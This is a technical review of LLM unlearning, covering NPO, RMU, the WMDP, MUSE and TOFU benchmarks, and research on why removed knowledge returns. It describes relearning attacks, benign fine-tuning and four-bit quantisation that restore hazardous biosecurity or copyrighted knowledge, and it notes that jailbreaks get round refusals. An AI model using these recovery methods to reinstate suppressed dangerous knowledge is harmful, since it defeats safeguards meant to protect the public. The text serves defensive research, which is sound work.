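# Making LLM unlearning survive later fine-tuning: sharpness-aware minimisation and invariance penalties

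## What unlearning does and how its reversal is measured

Machine unlearning is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model while keeping its other abilities. In a large language model (LLM), the target may be somebody's medical records, the text of a copyrighted novel, or facts that would help someone make a biological weapon. Fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts a finished model to a new task, often brings the knowledge back, even when the new data has nothing to do with it. Two papers that share three authors propose ways to prevent this. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, train the model so that the knowledge stays forgotten under small changes to its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient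 Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, add a penalty computed on an unrelated task, such as school mathematics.

### Why not simply retrain

The clean way to make a model forget a document is to remove it from the training data and retrain from scratch. For a model with billions of weights, this takes far too much computation to repeat for every request, and Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) call it computationally infeasible in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*. A developer also cannot find the unwanted facts in the weights and delete them, because the network spreads them over many weights that also store knowledge the model should keep.

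Developers can also train a model to refuse dangerous questions. But this leaves the knowledge in the model, so a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the refusal) can still extract it. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argued for unlearning on the ground that a jailbroken model can't reveal knowledge it lacks.

That argument holds only if the knowledge is really gone. Shankar and colleagues, who survey the methods up to the middle of 2026, distinguish three outcomes: the model merely stops expressing a fact, its internal representation of the fact weakens, or it truly forgets, meaning it is equivalent to a model that never saw the data. They find no method that achieves true forgetting. It's therefore safest to assume that something recoverable remains, and how much that matters depends largely on who has the chance to recover it.

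If a company serves its model only through a chat window, outsiders can send prompts but can't touch the weights, so it hardly matters whether the forgetting would survive fine-tuning. If the company also lets customers fine-tune the model through its servers, they can change the weights, but Li and colleagues point out that the company can run the unlearning afterwards, before it serves the altered model. Once the company publishes the weights, anyone can train their own copy for as long as they like, and the company can't recall that copy or run the unlearning on it again.

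Most of these people will mean no harm. Wang and colleagues note that industrial pipelines often include fine-tuning after unlearning, to fit the model to a particular job. A firm that fine-tunes an open model to sort its mail could restore the model's knowledge of hazardous biology without noticing.

### The objective, and three ways of forgetting

Nearly all the work on the subject starts from the same optimisation problem. Write $\theta$ for the weights, $D_f$ for the forget set (the data whose influence the developer wants to remove) and $D_r$ for the retain set (the data on which performance must hold up). Unlearning then looks for

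$$\min_\theta \; \ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r).$$

The forget loss $\ell_f$ is low when the model fails to show the knowledge. The retain loss $\ell_r$ is usually the ordinary training loss, which is low when the model predicts the next word of the retain set well. The number $\lambda \ge 0$ sets the weight of the retain loss relative to the forget loss. If $\lambda$ is zero, training can lower the forget loss by damaging the whole model, and if $\lambda$ is very large, the model forgets almost nothing.

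The choice of retain set also affects how well unlearning works. For biosecurity, Li and colleagues used scientific papers as the forget set and Wikitext, a general corpus, as the retain set. They had also collected a retain set of ordinary biology, but their method worked better when the retain text was clearly different from the forget text, because training on similar text can restore what unlearning has just removed.

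Unlearning methods differ mainly in the forget loss. Gradient difference, which dates from 2022, takes the ordinary training loss $L$ and flips its sign on the forget set. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, write the whole objective as

$$-L(\theta; D_f) + \alpha\, L(\theta; D_r),$$

with $\alpha$ in the role of $\lambda$. At $\alpha = 0$ this is plain gradient ascent: training run backwards on the text to forget. The trouble is that $L$ has no ceiling. The optimiser can always make a text less likely than it already is, so the objective can go on falling long after the model has forgotten the text, and the damage spreads to everything else.

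Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a repair for this runaway. Its starting point is direct preference optimisation, a standard way of training models on pairs of answers of which people preferred one. As *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) sets out, NPO drops the preferred answer and keeps only the dispreferred one, which is the forget-set text. The loss is

$$\ell_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

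Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the current model gives to the forget-set text $y$ after the prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability from a frozen copy made before unlearning. The two are equal at the start, so their ratio is 1 and the logarithm in the loss is $\log 2$. As the text becomes less likely, the ratio and the logarithm both fall towards 0. The loss therefore has a lower bound, and *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) attributes the method's stability to this bound.

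Differentiating makes the braking visible. Call the ratio $r$. Each forget-set example pulls on the weights in the same direction as in gradient ascent, but with its force multiplied by

$$\frac{2r^\beta}{1+r^\beta},$$

which is 1 at the start and shrinks to 0 as the model forgets. The parameter $\beta$ decides how soon. At $\beta = 0.1$, the value Fan and colleagues use for books and news, a passage that has become a million times less likely still pulls with about 40 per cent of its first force, so the brake is a gentle one. As $\beta$ goes to 0 the brake disappears, and NPO turns back into gradient ascent, as *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) also notes.

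Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) ignores the model's output and works on its activations, the vectors of numbers that each layer of the network hands to the next. Write $h_\theta(x)$ for the activations at one chosen layer when the model reads the text $x$, and $h_{\text{ref}}(x)$ for the activations of the frozen original. Up to averaging over the words of a text, RMU minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\lVert h_\theta(x) - c\,u\rVert^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_r}\lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\text{ref}}(x)\rVert^2,$$

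where $u$ is a random vector, drawn once and then kept, and $c$ is a number that sets its length. On hazardous text the later layers receive something close to noise. On everything else they should receive what they always did. RMU changes only a few layers; in Fan and colleagues' experiments it updates layers 5 to 7 of a model with 32. An early draft of Li and colleagues' paper had a close relative in its place, contrastive unlearn tuning (CUT), which shifted activations along a direction from "expert" to "novice" instead of towards a random vector.

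### Relearning attacks and benign fine-tuning

Let $\theta_u$ be the weights after unlearning. A relearning attack is fine-tuning on a few forget-set examples to bring the knowledge back, and Fan and colleagues write it as an optimisation over a change $\delta$ to those weights:

$$\min_\delta \; \ell_{\text{relearn}}(\theta_u + \delta; D_f').$$

The attacker starts from the unlearned model and uses $D_f'$, a much smaller subset of the forget set, to search for a change to the weights that undoes the forgetting. The relearning loss $\ell_{\text{relearn}}$ can be the forget loss with its sign flipped or the ordinary training loss. On hazardous biology, Fan and colleagues test the attack with one pass through 20, 40 or 60 examples. The small number of examples matters because someone who already had the whole forget set would have much less use for the model.

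Benign fine-tuning is the same operation on data unrelated to the forgotten knowledge, with no intent to restore it. Wang and colleagues use six tasks, including solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K), sorting news stories by topic (AGNews) and judging whether a film review is favourable (SST-2). They train until accuracy on the new task changes by less than 1 per cent over three passes through the data. Because benign fine-tuning uses unrelated data but can involve much more training, it isn't obvious in advance whether it is a harder test than a deliberate attempt to restore the knowledge.

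The papers differ slightly on what counts as a relearning attack. Fan and colleagues also include fine-tuning on 60 examples from GSM8K, AGNews or SST-2, which is very light benign fine-tuning by the definitions used here.

### Three benchmarks

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) is a set of four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, written by academics and technical consultants. The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* reports 3,668 questions. They test knowledge that leads up to dangerous knowledge or is closely related to it, because questions on the dangerous knowledge itself would have made the benchmark usable as a manual. The biosecurity part, WMDP-Bio, matters most for the two defences.

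To check whether this proxy tracks the real hazard, Li and colleagues used 122 biosecurity questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Models scored about the same on these as on the public set, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that models that forget the proxy also forget the more dangerous material, at least for knowledge that multiple-choice questions can test. Li and colleagues stress that a high score doesn't make a model dangerous, since the model may still be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

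MUSE is a copyright benchmark in which the model has to forget either the Harry Potter series (Books) or a collection of BBC articles (News). Its verbatim memorisation score measures how closely the model's continuation of a passage matches the original text, and its knowledge memorisation score measures how well the model answers questions about the content. Both run from 0 to 100, and lower is better on the forget set. In Fan and colleagues' measurements, the original Books model scores 99.56 on verbatim memorisation and 58.32 on knowledge memorisation, and NPO reduces both to zero. NPO also cuts knowledge memorisation on the retain set from 67.01 to 34.71, so the model loses knowledge it was meant to keep.

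MUSE calls for some caution because its models' last exposure to the books or articles came through fine-tuning. Zephyr-7B, the usual model for WMDP, learned its biology during pretraining, the long first phase in which a model is trained on a large part of the web. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model more superficially than pretraining does. If they are right, forgetting may be easier in MUSE than in the cases that worry people.

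MMLU measures whether unlearning has damaged a model's general ability. It consists of four-choice exam questions on dozens of subjects, from law to college biology. Damage tends to appear in subjects close to the unlearned material. When Li and colleagues applied CUT to Zephyr-7B, overall MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.5 to 57.0 per cent and accuracy on college biology stayed about the same, but accuracy on virology and computer security dropped a great deal.

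### How to read forget quality

The papers report WMDP results as one minus accuracy, calling this "unlearning effectiveness" or "forget quality". Forget quality is the better name. A higher score means more forgetting, but the scale is easy to misread because neither end is where one would expect.

Researchers still use Zephyr-7B for this test, as in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), although the 2023 open model is small by today's standards. Before unlearning, it answers about 64 per cent of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly, so its forget quality is 0.36. Guessing at random among four answers would get a quarter right, for a forget quality of about 0.75. The meaningful range is therefore 0.36 to 0.75, with a midpoint of about 0.55. A score well above 0.75 would be a bad sign, because a model can only avoid the right answers that reliably if it still retains some information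 about which they are.

Fan and colleagues unlearn Zephyr-7B with NPO and reach a score of 0.74. The score is one minus accuracy, so the model's answers are close to chance. After a relearning attack with 60 examples, the score falls to 0.37. Although the score has only halved, the recovery is complete, because the model answers as well as it did before unlearning.

The relearning gap, which is accuracy after the attack minus accuracy before it, needs the same care. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, an attack of the same size lowers the forgetting score (higher means more forgotten) from 0.52 to 0.37 for an NPO model and from 0.68 to 0.36 for an RMU model, giving gaps of 0.15 and 0.32. Both models return to about where they were before unlearning. NPO's gap is about half of RMU's because NPO had not forgotten much in the first place, so the smaller gap does not show that it is more robust.

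The two papers' NPO models also differ in forget quality before any attack, with Fan and colleagues' model scoring 0.74 and Wang and colleagues' 0.52. Loss of general ability explains at least part of this gap. Fan and colleagues' model has fallen to 44 per cent on MMLU, while Wang and colleagues' still scores 56.7 per cent, against 58.2 per cent for the original. Comparing forget quality across papers therefore means little without the MMLU scores. The starting forget quality also depends on the model, and is 0.28 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Wang and colleagues also use. To measure performance during later fine-tuning, Wang and colleagues average forget quality over three points in the run and call the result robust accuracy.

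Multiple-choice scoring usually takes whichever of the letters A to D the model assigns the highest probability, so a model can score respectably even if it would write gibberish when answering freely. This can make unlearning look more successful than it was, since a broken model also scores near chance. It can also exaggerate how much knowledge an attack recovers. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examined the recovered answers more closely and found only 40 to 47 per cent of them genuine; the others contradicted themselves or were incoherent. This single qualitative check shouldn't carry much weight, but it is a reason to treat "full recovery" as a statement about test scores.

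### Knowledge recovered or knowledge taught

If an attacker fine-tunes an unlearned model on virology and it then does well on virology questions, the training may have uncovered knowledge that was still in the model, or it may have taught the model virology again after the unlearning had fully removed it. Counting how many training steps the attacker needed doesn't show which happened because, as Deeb and Roger point out, nobody knows how many steps would indicate that the knowledge was gone.

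Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by splitting the forget set. Its facts must be independent of one another, so that knowing some doesn't help guess the rest. The developer unlearns all of them. The facts are then divided at random into two parts, $T$ and $V$, with 628 and 157 facts in their experiments. The attacker retrains the model on $T$ only, and the attack is scored by the model's accuracy on $V$.

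The retraining can't have taught the model the facts in $V$, because they aren't in $T$ and don't follow from it. It can, however, undo a general suppression of such facts. So if accuracy on $V$ rises, those facts must have remained in the weights after unlearning. Deeb and Roger define removal precisely. For example, if the question is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949, unlearning has removed the answer if the resulting weights would be the same, apart from random variation in training, had the true answer been the other year. Formally, the mutual information between the unlearned weights $U(\theta)$ and the answer $Y$ is zero: $I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$.

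They report the outcome as a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining on } T}.$$

The original model goes through the same retraining because practice with the question format may slightly improve any model's score, and that improvement shouldn't count as recovery. Guessing keeps the recovery rate above zero. If the original model scores 80 per cent on four-choice questions, a model that retains none of the knowledge still has a recovery rate of about 31 per cent. The rates that Deeb and Roger found for knowledge from pretraining are far higher, all at least 88 per cent.

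The measurement is valid only if the facts are independent of each other. Several questions in the published version of WMDP draw on the same piece of information, so Deeb and Roger filtered the dataset. They also created a dataset of random names paired with random birth years, in which no fact can be inferred from the others, and checked it on a model that had never seen any of the data. After retraining on $T$, that model scored at most 31.2 per cent on $V$, slightly above chance.

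The birthday results also show that retraining doesn't always recover much of the unlearned information. This is reassuring, because a test that always found hidden knowledge would be useless. According to *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, the first version of the dataset gave some names two different birthdays, and retraining seemed to recover the "forgotten" dates. After Deeb and Roger fixed the mistake, retraining recovered little after gradient difference, though it still recovered a lot after RMU.

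A low recovery rate is less conclusive than a high one. Deeb and Roger concede that each fact might remain hidden in a different part of the network, in which case retraining on some facts would not recover the others. The method also doesn't work for skills such as programming, which are hard to split into independent pieces so that some can be held back. And safety may not require removal if a developer can make the knowledge hard enough to reach.

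Fan and colleagues and Wang and colleagues don't split the forget set in this way. Their relearning attacks use the WMDP forget corpus, whose biosecurity portion consists of papers that also provided material for the test questions, so the attacker's 60 examples may contain a few of the answers. So little text seems unlikely to teach a model enough to restore its original score, but the design doesn't rule out some contribution. Benign fine-tuning on GSM8K avoids this problem because the dataset contains school mathematics and no virology. If a model's virology knowledge returns after this training, unlearning hadn't removed it.

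## Why forgotten knowledge returns after a little fine-tuning

When a few dozen examples restore something a model had supposedly forgotten, the knowledge most likely never left the weights. Several experiments support this. Researchers agree less on why so little training is enough. They have pointed to the topic of the new data, its sentence structure, the directions in which unlearning moves the activations, and the shape of the loss around the unlearned weights.

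### How much comes back

Deeb and Roger report a recovery rate of at least 88 per cent, which their abstract loosely describes as a share of the accuracy before unlearning. This is different from the share of lost accuracy that comes back. Suppose the original model scores 80 per cent and unlearning cuts this to chance, 25 per cent. A recovery rate of 88 per cent then means a score of about 70 per cent, so the attack has regained 45 of the 55 lost points, a little over 80 per cent of them.

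Retraining recovered most of the knowledge whether the model had been unlearned with gradient difference, RMU or a method that trains it on wrong answers. This held for three kinds of facts from pretraining: dates of twentieth-century events, a filtered version of WMDP, and MMLU. In the MMLU test, the retraining questions came from different groups of subjects than the test questions, so the attacker did not need questions on the subjects being recovered.

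Deeb and Roger tested whether the retain loss had limited the unlearning. On the historical dates, they strengthened RMU until accuracy on the retained material fell to 25 per cent. Accuracy on the forgotten dates was still high after retraining, so the stronger unlearning had damaged knowledge the model was supposed to keep without removing the dates.

They also built a case in which they knew the facts were hidden. They taught a model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98 per cent correctly, and then unlearned some of those birthdays by training only the second half. This left the first half unchanged, so it still held the dates. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35 per cent, while accuracy on the others stayed at 82 per cent. Retraining on part of the forgotten set quickly raised accuracy on the rest of that set to 83 per cent.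 So the method can find hidden knowledge even when unlearning targets only some of the people in a similar group.

Knowledge acquired through fine-tuning is the exception. When Deeb and Roger taught the birthdays to the whole model, the recovery rate after gradient difference or training on wrong answers was below 35 per cent, not far above chance. "Unlearning only hides knowledge" is therefore a good summary for pretraining knowledge under these methods, but it doesn't hold in every case.

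### Rounding the weights is enough

Companies often round a model's weights to fewer digits so that it fits on cheaper hardware, a step known as quantisation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that quantisation alone can undo unlearning. On the MUSE benchmark, unlearning methods that include some protection for the retain set left on average 21 per cent of the unwanted knowledge at full precision, and 83 per cent after rounding to four bits.

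One of their models was trained to forget the Harry Potter books by gradient ascent, with a penalty for drifting from the original model on the retain set. Rounding its weights raised its verbatim memorisation score from 13.0 to 75.6. The same rounding lowered the original model's score from 99.8 to 85.3, so the unlearned model reached about 89 per cent of the original's score after rounding. A model that had never seen the books scored 14.3 before rounding and 13.6 after, so rounding doesn't create knowledge of Harry Potter. It also uses no training data that could teach the model about the books.

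The arithmetic is simple. With $N$ bits, the rounded value of a weight $w$ is

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \text{Round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}},$$

where the maximum runs over a block of weights. If the largest weight is 200, a number chosen for illustration, four-bit rounding has steps of 25, and every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 becomes zero. With eight bits the steps are about 1.56. Now let unlearning move each weight by 1. If the weights lie evenly across the steps, the move carries 4 per cent of them over a boundary at four bits and 64 per cent at eight. So at four bits, 96 per cent of the weights end up exactly where they would have been without any unlearning. This fits the finding that eight-bit rounding restores almost nothing.

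Unlearning moves weights so little because developers want to protect the rest of the model. Zhang and colleagues note that MUSE uses a peak learning rate (the size of each training step) of $10^{-5}$, against $3 \times 10^{-4}$ for the original training of Llama 3 8B. They propose a larger learning rate, applied only to the parts of the network with the steepest forget loss. For NPO on the Harry Potter books, this cut verbatim memorisation after the weights were rounded from 66.0 to zero, but knowledge on the retain set also fell, from 53.2 to 43.2. With gradient ascent, the model's score on a test of truthfulness dropped from 35.1 to 0.2.

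The rounding result shows that the unlearned weights lie close to weights that have the knowledge. This closeness alone makes it plausible that fine-tuning would restore the knowledge quickly, but it doesn't explain why some fine-tuning data does so faster than other data.

### Shared content or shared form

One explanation is that the new data triggers the model's memory of the old data. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) call this effect benign relearning. "Benign" refers to the harmless text that an attacker fine-tunes on to recover the forgotten knowledge.

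Hu and colleagues kept the answers out of the relearning data. In TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, the model had to forget ten authors. The researchers picked one book by each, left out every question that mentions it, and checked whether a model fine-tuned on some of the remaining questions would produce the title. In a similar test on Harry Potter, they left out every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" and checked whether the model would produce her name. After light unlearning, the models produced the missing words in more than 70 per cent of cases. They did so less often after longer unlearning, which fits the idea that distance in the weights matters.

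For WMDP, the researchers took 15 questions, found public articles on the same subjects and had a GPT model write paragraphs of general background that answered none of the test questions. An AI judge then scored free-text answers to 70 questions on a scale of 1 to 10. The average was 1.27 after unlearning with gradient ascent and 6.2 after fine-tuning on the background paragraphs, close to the score before unlearning. Part of the rise may be recovered fluency rather than knowledge, because the judge rates the quality of an answer and some unlearned models write near-gibberish.

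Hu and colleagues easily recovered multiple-choice answers from a model unlearned with RMU, but they could not get it to complete sentences as it had before unlearning.

They suggest that the forget loss lowers the probability of each word given the words before it but leaves associations between words in place, so if fine-tuning restores one word, an associated word follows. To test this, they trained a model on long lists of common first names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" recurred, unlearned the lists, and then fine-tuned on text that stops at "Anthony". They counted how often the model then produced the pair.

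| Fine-tuning steps | Pair occurs once | Pair occurs 3 times | Pair occurs 5 times | Pair occurs 7 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

The name "Mark" was nowhere in the fine-tuning text, so the association must have survived the unlearning, and its strength clearly mattered. In a follow-up, Hu and colleagues varied the fine-tuning text. English text ending in "Anthony" restored the pair every time, lists of English women's names 20 per cent of the time, and gibberish 9 per cent. They interpreted this as an effect of how related the text was to the forgotten material. But Japanese text ending in "Anthony" restored the pair no more often than gibberish did. The lists of women's names did better without containing "Anthony", and they resemble the forgotten lists mainly in form.

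*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) argues that form is the main cause. Yoon and colleagues first re-tested BLUR, a benchmark that shares some authors with Hu and colleagues' paper. In the original BLUR results, fine-tuning on data closer in topic to the forgotten material restored more of it. But BLUR's datasets differ in size, and recovery was measured after one pass through each, so the larger ones produced more updates to the weights. When Yoon and colleagues gave every dataset the same number of steps and took the best recovery score along the way, most of the advantage of closer topics disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, the filler text "Lorem ipsum" restored about as much as passages about Harry Potter.

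Their main experiment separates topic from form directly. A Llama 2 7B model had to forget ten TOFU authors, and the test asked for the full name of an author born at a certain place and time. One relearning set contained other questions about the same ten authors, such as what they write or where they were born. Another asked for full names in the same wording, but for different authors. To measure similarity of form, they used

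$$\text{Sim}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)},$$

where $d$ is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one sentence into the other, and $|s|$ is the length of a sentence. "Born in Oslo" and "Born in Rome" differ by four substitutions in twelve characters, so their similarity is 0.67. The questions in the same wording had an average similarity of 0.45 to the test questions, and those about the same authors 0.23.

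Relearning data with similar wording restored more than data about the same authors under all three unlearning methods tested. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the similarly worded set brought names back within a few updates. The same-author set restored nothing, however long relearning continued, even though many of its questions contain the names the model was supposed to recover. Neither set restored any names in a model that had never seen the ten authors, so the names can't have come from the relearning data.

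Yoon and colleagues attribute this to unlearning that suppresses the phrasing of an answer more than its content. They split each answer into its template ("The full name of the author is") and its keywords (the name). During unlearning, the loss on the template rises faster than the loss on the keywords. The forget set repeats the same phrasing, so the easiest way to make all its answers unlikely is to suppress that phrasing. Fine-tuning on similar sentences restores the phrasing, and the model then produces the name again.

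The proposed remedy is to have GPT-4o paraphrase the forget questions in many ways before unlearning. This lowered their average similarity to the relearning set from 0.45 to 0.22. After 50 steps of unlearning on the paraphrases, no names came back. Forgetting also took fewer steps, which did less damage to the model. Its average score on the retained authors was 0.31, compared with 0.16 when the original wording was used.

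This is good evidence about TOFU, whose questions are unusually uniform and whose facts the model learned through fine-tuning, but it is weaker as a general theory. The WMDP forget set consists of scientific papers, which have no single template to suppress. In the BLUR re-test, the three Harry Potter datasets had similarity scores of 0.19, 0.18 and 0.18, which are too close to explain much. The re-test does show that topic matters less than BLUR had suggested.

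Shared form could explain Deeb and Roger's result. They unlearned facts written as plain statements, but retrained and tested the model on multiple-choice questions, so the retraining and test questions had the same layout even when their subjects were unrelated. Neither topic nor wording can explain why knowledge returns after rounding the model's weights, because rounding uses no text.

### The geometry of activations

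Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, look for the cause inside the network. For every word that Llama 3.1 8B reads, each of its 32 layers produces a vector of 4,096 numbers. The vectors from a whole forget set form a cloud of points that is much longer in some directions than in others. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the cloud is longest, then the longest direction at right angles to it, and so on. These directions are the principal components $v_1, v_2, \dots$, and $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the cloud along $v_k$. In this model, the first few components account for most of the variance and are called dominant, while the thousands of others are called minor.

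Call the activations before unlearning $h_o$, after unlearning $h_u$, and after a relearning attack $h_r$. The change ratio is the share of the total movement that unlearning causes along one component:

$$\text{change}_k = \frac{|\langle h_u - h_o,\, v_k\rangle|}{\sum_j |\langle h_u - h_o,\, v_j\rangle|}.$$

The angle brackets pick out how far a vector extends along a component. The recovery ratio is the part of that movement which relearning reverses:

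$$\text{recovery}_k = \frac{\langle h_u - h_r,\, v_k\rangle}{\langle h_u - h_o,\, v_k\rangle}.$$

It is 1 if the activations return to where they started and 0 if they stay where unlearning put them. An invented example with only two components shows how the ratios work:

| | Before | After unlearning | After the attack | Change ratio | Recovery ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant component | 10 | 2 | 9.5 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
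| Minor component | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Measurements on the real model show the same pattern. Unlearning moves the activations mainly along the dominant components. Relearning often reverses more than 90 per cent of that movement, but far less of the movement along the minor components. Xiao and colleagues found this for gradient ascent, NPO and RMU, and with forget sets cut to a quarter of their size.

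Their first theorem shows that the average squared displacement along $v_k$ grows in proportion to $\sigma_k^2$, apart from a small noise term. This makes the change ratio somewhat less surprising than it looks. If the cloud is a hundred times longer in one direction than in another, a displacement a hundred times larger in that direction is the same fraction of the cloud's length. Unlearning barely moves the minor components in absolute terms, but the movement may not be small relative to their spread.

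The second theorem concerns the speed of the return and does more of the explaining. Suppose unlearning has shifted the activations by some distance along $v_k$. During relearning, the shift that remains shrinks at a rate proportional to its current size, with the factor $c\,\sigma_k^2$, where $c$ is a constant that depends on the training. After $T_r$ steps, a fraction $\exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2 T_r)$ is left, so

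$$\text{recovery}_k \approx 1 - \exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\, T_r).$$

If a dominant component has $c\,\sigma_k^2 = 1$ and a minor one has $c\,\sigma_k^2 = 0.01$, five steps of relearning restore $1 - e^{-5}$, or 99 per cent, of the first and $1 - e^{-0.05}$, or 5 per cent, of the second. A short attack therefore reverses nearly all of the unlearning along the dominant component but little of it along the minor one. With more steps, however, recovery approaches 100 per cent for both. The minor component reaches 99 per cent after about 460 steps, which a determined attacker could easily run.

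Xiao and colleagues give a further reason why training might not reach some components of the activations. They divide the variance along each component into a part shared by texts on the same subject and a part peculiar to each text. Training updates average over a batch of texts, so the shared part adds up while the peculiar part mostly cancels. If $\rho_k$ is the shared fraction and $B$ is the number of texts in a batch, the signal-to-noise ratio is about $\sqrt{B\rho_k/(1-\rho_k)}$. With 16 texts, this is 12 when 90 per cent of the variance is shared and 0.4 when 1 per cent is. They argue that the variance along dominant components is mostly shared because these components carry regularities of topic and syntax. If so, explanations based on the form of the relearning data and on the geometry of the activations describe the same process.

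The theorems rest on a linearisation. They treat the activations as a straight-line function of the change in the weights,

$$h_\theta(x) \approx h_o(x) + J(x)\,\Delta\theta,$$

where $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives at the original weights. This is reasonable while the changes are small, and the rounding result suggests that they often are. A stronger simplification comes next: an update computed on one text moves the activations on every other text by the same amount. That holds exactly only in an idealised network of infinite width. Taken literally, it would make selective forgetting impossible, since the retain set would move along with the forget set. The formulas are therefore best read as rough scaling rules. The second theorem also assumes that the relearning data has the same dominant components as the forget set. For an attacker who holds part of the forget set this is plausible,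 but for someone who fine-tunes on school mathematics it needs checking.

To test whether the link was causal, Xiao and colleagues removed some components from the activations before computing the forget loss, so that unlearning had to use the rest. Removing the dominant components should then make the forgetting last longer. On cybersecurity questions, accuracy after the attack was 31.6 per cent with the dominant components removed, 36.9 with the same number of lower-ranked components removed and 37.6 with random directions removed. On biology questions, the figures were 26.4, 29.3 and 29.7. Both results match the prediction, but the biology test had only about 29 questions, so a three-point difference is about one question. The unlearning method they built on this idea also lowers accuracy after an attack in most of their benchmark comparisons.

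### A steep forget loss

Another possible explanation, from Fan and colleagues, is that unlearning stops at weights where the forget loss is low but rises steeply if the weights move a short way in some direction. Later training that happens to move the weights that way will undo the forgetting, whatever the training was for. If the loss is flat nearby, the same change has little effect.

This is still a hypothesis. The experiments above show that a small change to the weights can restore knowledge, but they don't measure how steeply the forget loss rises around the unlearned weights. Four-bit rounding is poor evidence for it because rounding gives most of the weights the same values as the original model's weights after rounding, rather than moving them in an arbitrary direction.

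There is, however, a link to the geometric account. In an appendix, Xiao and colleagues approximate the curvature, in each direction, of the loss that an attacker minimises. For a single layer, this curvature is large in directions where both the layer's inputs and the training gradients vary a lot. Relearning is fastest in those directions, so "high variance" and "sharp" may often describe the same directions. But their calculation concerns the attacker's loss near the original weights, whereas the hypothesis concerns the forget loss near the unlearned weights.

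### What would tell the explanations apart

Most of these explanations can be true together. Unlearning that changes the weights only slightly leaves them close to their original values, the dominant components may be the directions in which fine-tuning reverses the change fastest, and text in a familiar form may push the weights in those directions. The explanations based on topic and form predict different answers about which data should restore the most knowledge, and the TOFU experiment favours form. A stronger test would unlearn knowledge from pretraining, then compare relearning for an equal number of steps on four datasets, covering each combination of same or different topic and same or different form relative to the unlearned text.

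Paraphrasing the forget set could test whether wording affects how long forgetting lasts by altering which components unlearning changes. If templates lie along the dominant components, unlearning on varied wording should shift the change ratios towards the minor ones. If forgetting lasts longer but the ratios don't change, wording affects it in some other way.

The steepness of the loss is harder to isolate as a cause. A researcher could move the unlearned weights the same distance in random directions and along the fine-tuning path, then measure how much knowledge returns in each case. If only the fine-tuning path restores it, the direction matters and the weights are not fragile in general. The loss could still be steep in a few directions, though, because a random move in billions of dimensions will almost always miss them.

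The other accounts have the most difficulty explaining why fine-tuning on unrelated tasks brings knowledge back. A school mathematics problem shares neither topic nor wording with a virology question, and nobody has shown that the two have the same dominant components. Steepness could explain the return without any such resemblance, as long as the new task moves the weights in a direction where the forget loss is steep. The most direct test is to flatten the forget loss and check whether the forgetting survives fine-tuning. Measuring the change ratios in the same experiment would show whether the flattening had worked by moving the forgetting into the minor components.

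## Training the forgetting to survive small weight changes

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) introduced sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a method for flattening a loss, in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*. They developed it to reduce overfitting in image classifiers, not to resist attacks on the weights, and it was applied to unlearning only later. SAM trains a model to have a low loss both at its current weights and at the worst point within a small distance of them. This distance, $\rho$, is called the perturbation radius.

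### A method for better generalisation

A large network can fit its training data in many different ways, and some of these work better on new data than others. An old idea in machine learning is that the better solutions lie where the training loss is flat. Foret and colleagues support it with a theorem. Write $w$ for the weights, $L_S$ for the loss on the training set and $L_D$ for the expected loss on new data. Then, with high probability over the choice of training set,

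$$L_D(w) \le \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert_2\le\rho} L_S(w+\epsilon) + h\!\left(\frac{\lVert w\rVert_2^2}{\rho^2}\right),$$

where $h$ is some increasing function. The first term on the right is the worst training loss within distance $\rho$ of the weights. SAM minimises this term, and replaces $h$ with a simple penalty on large weights.

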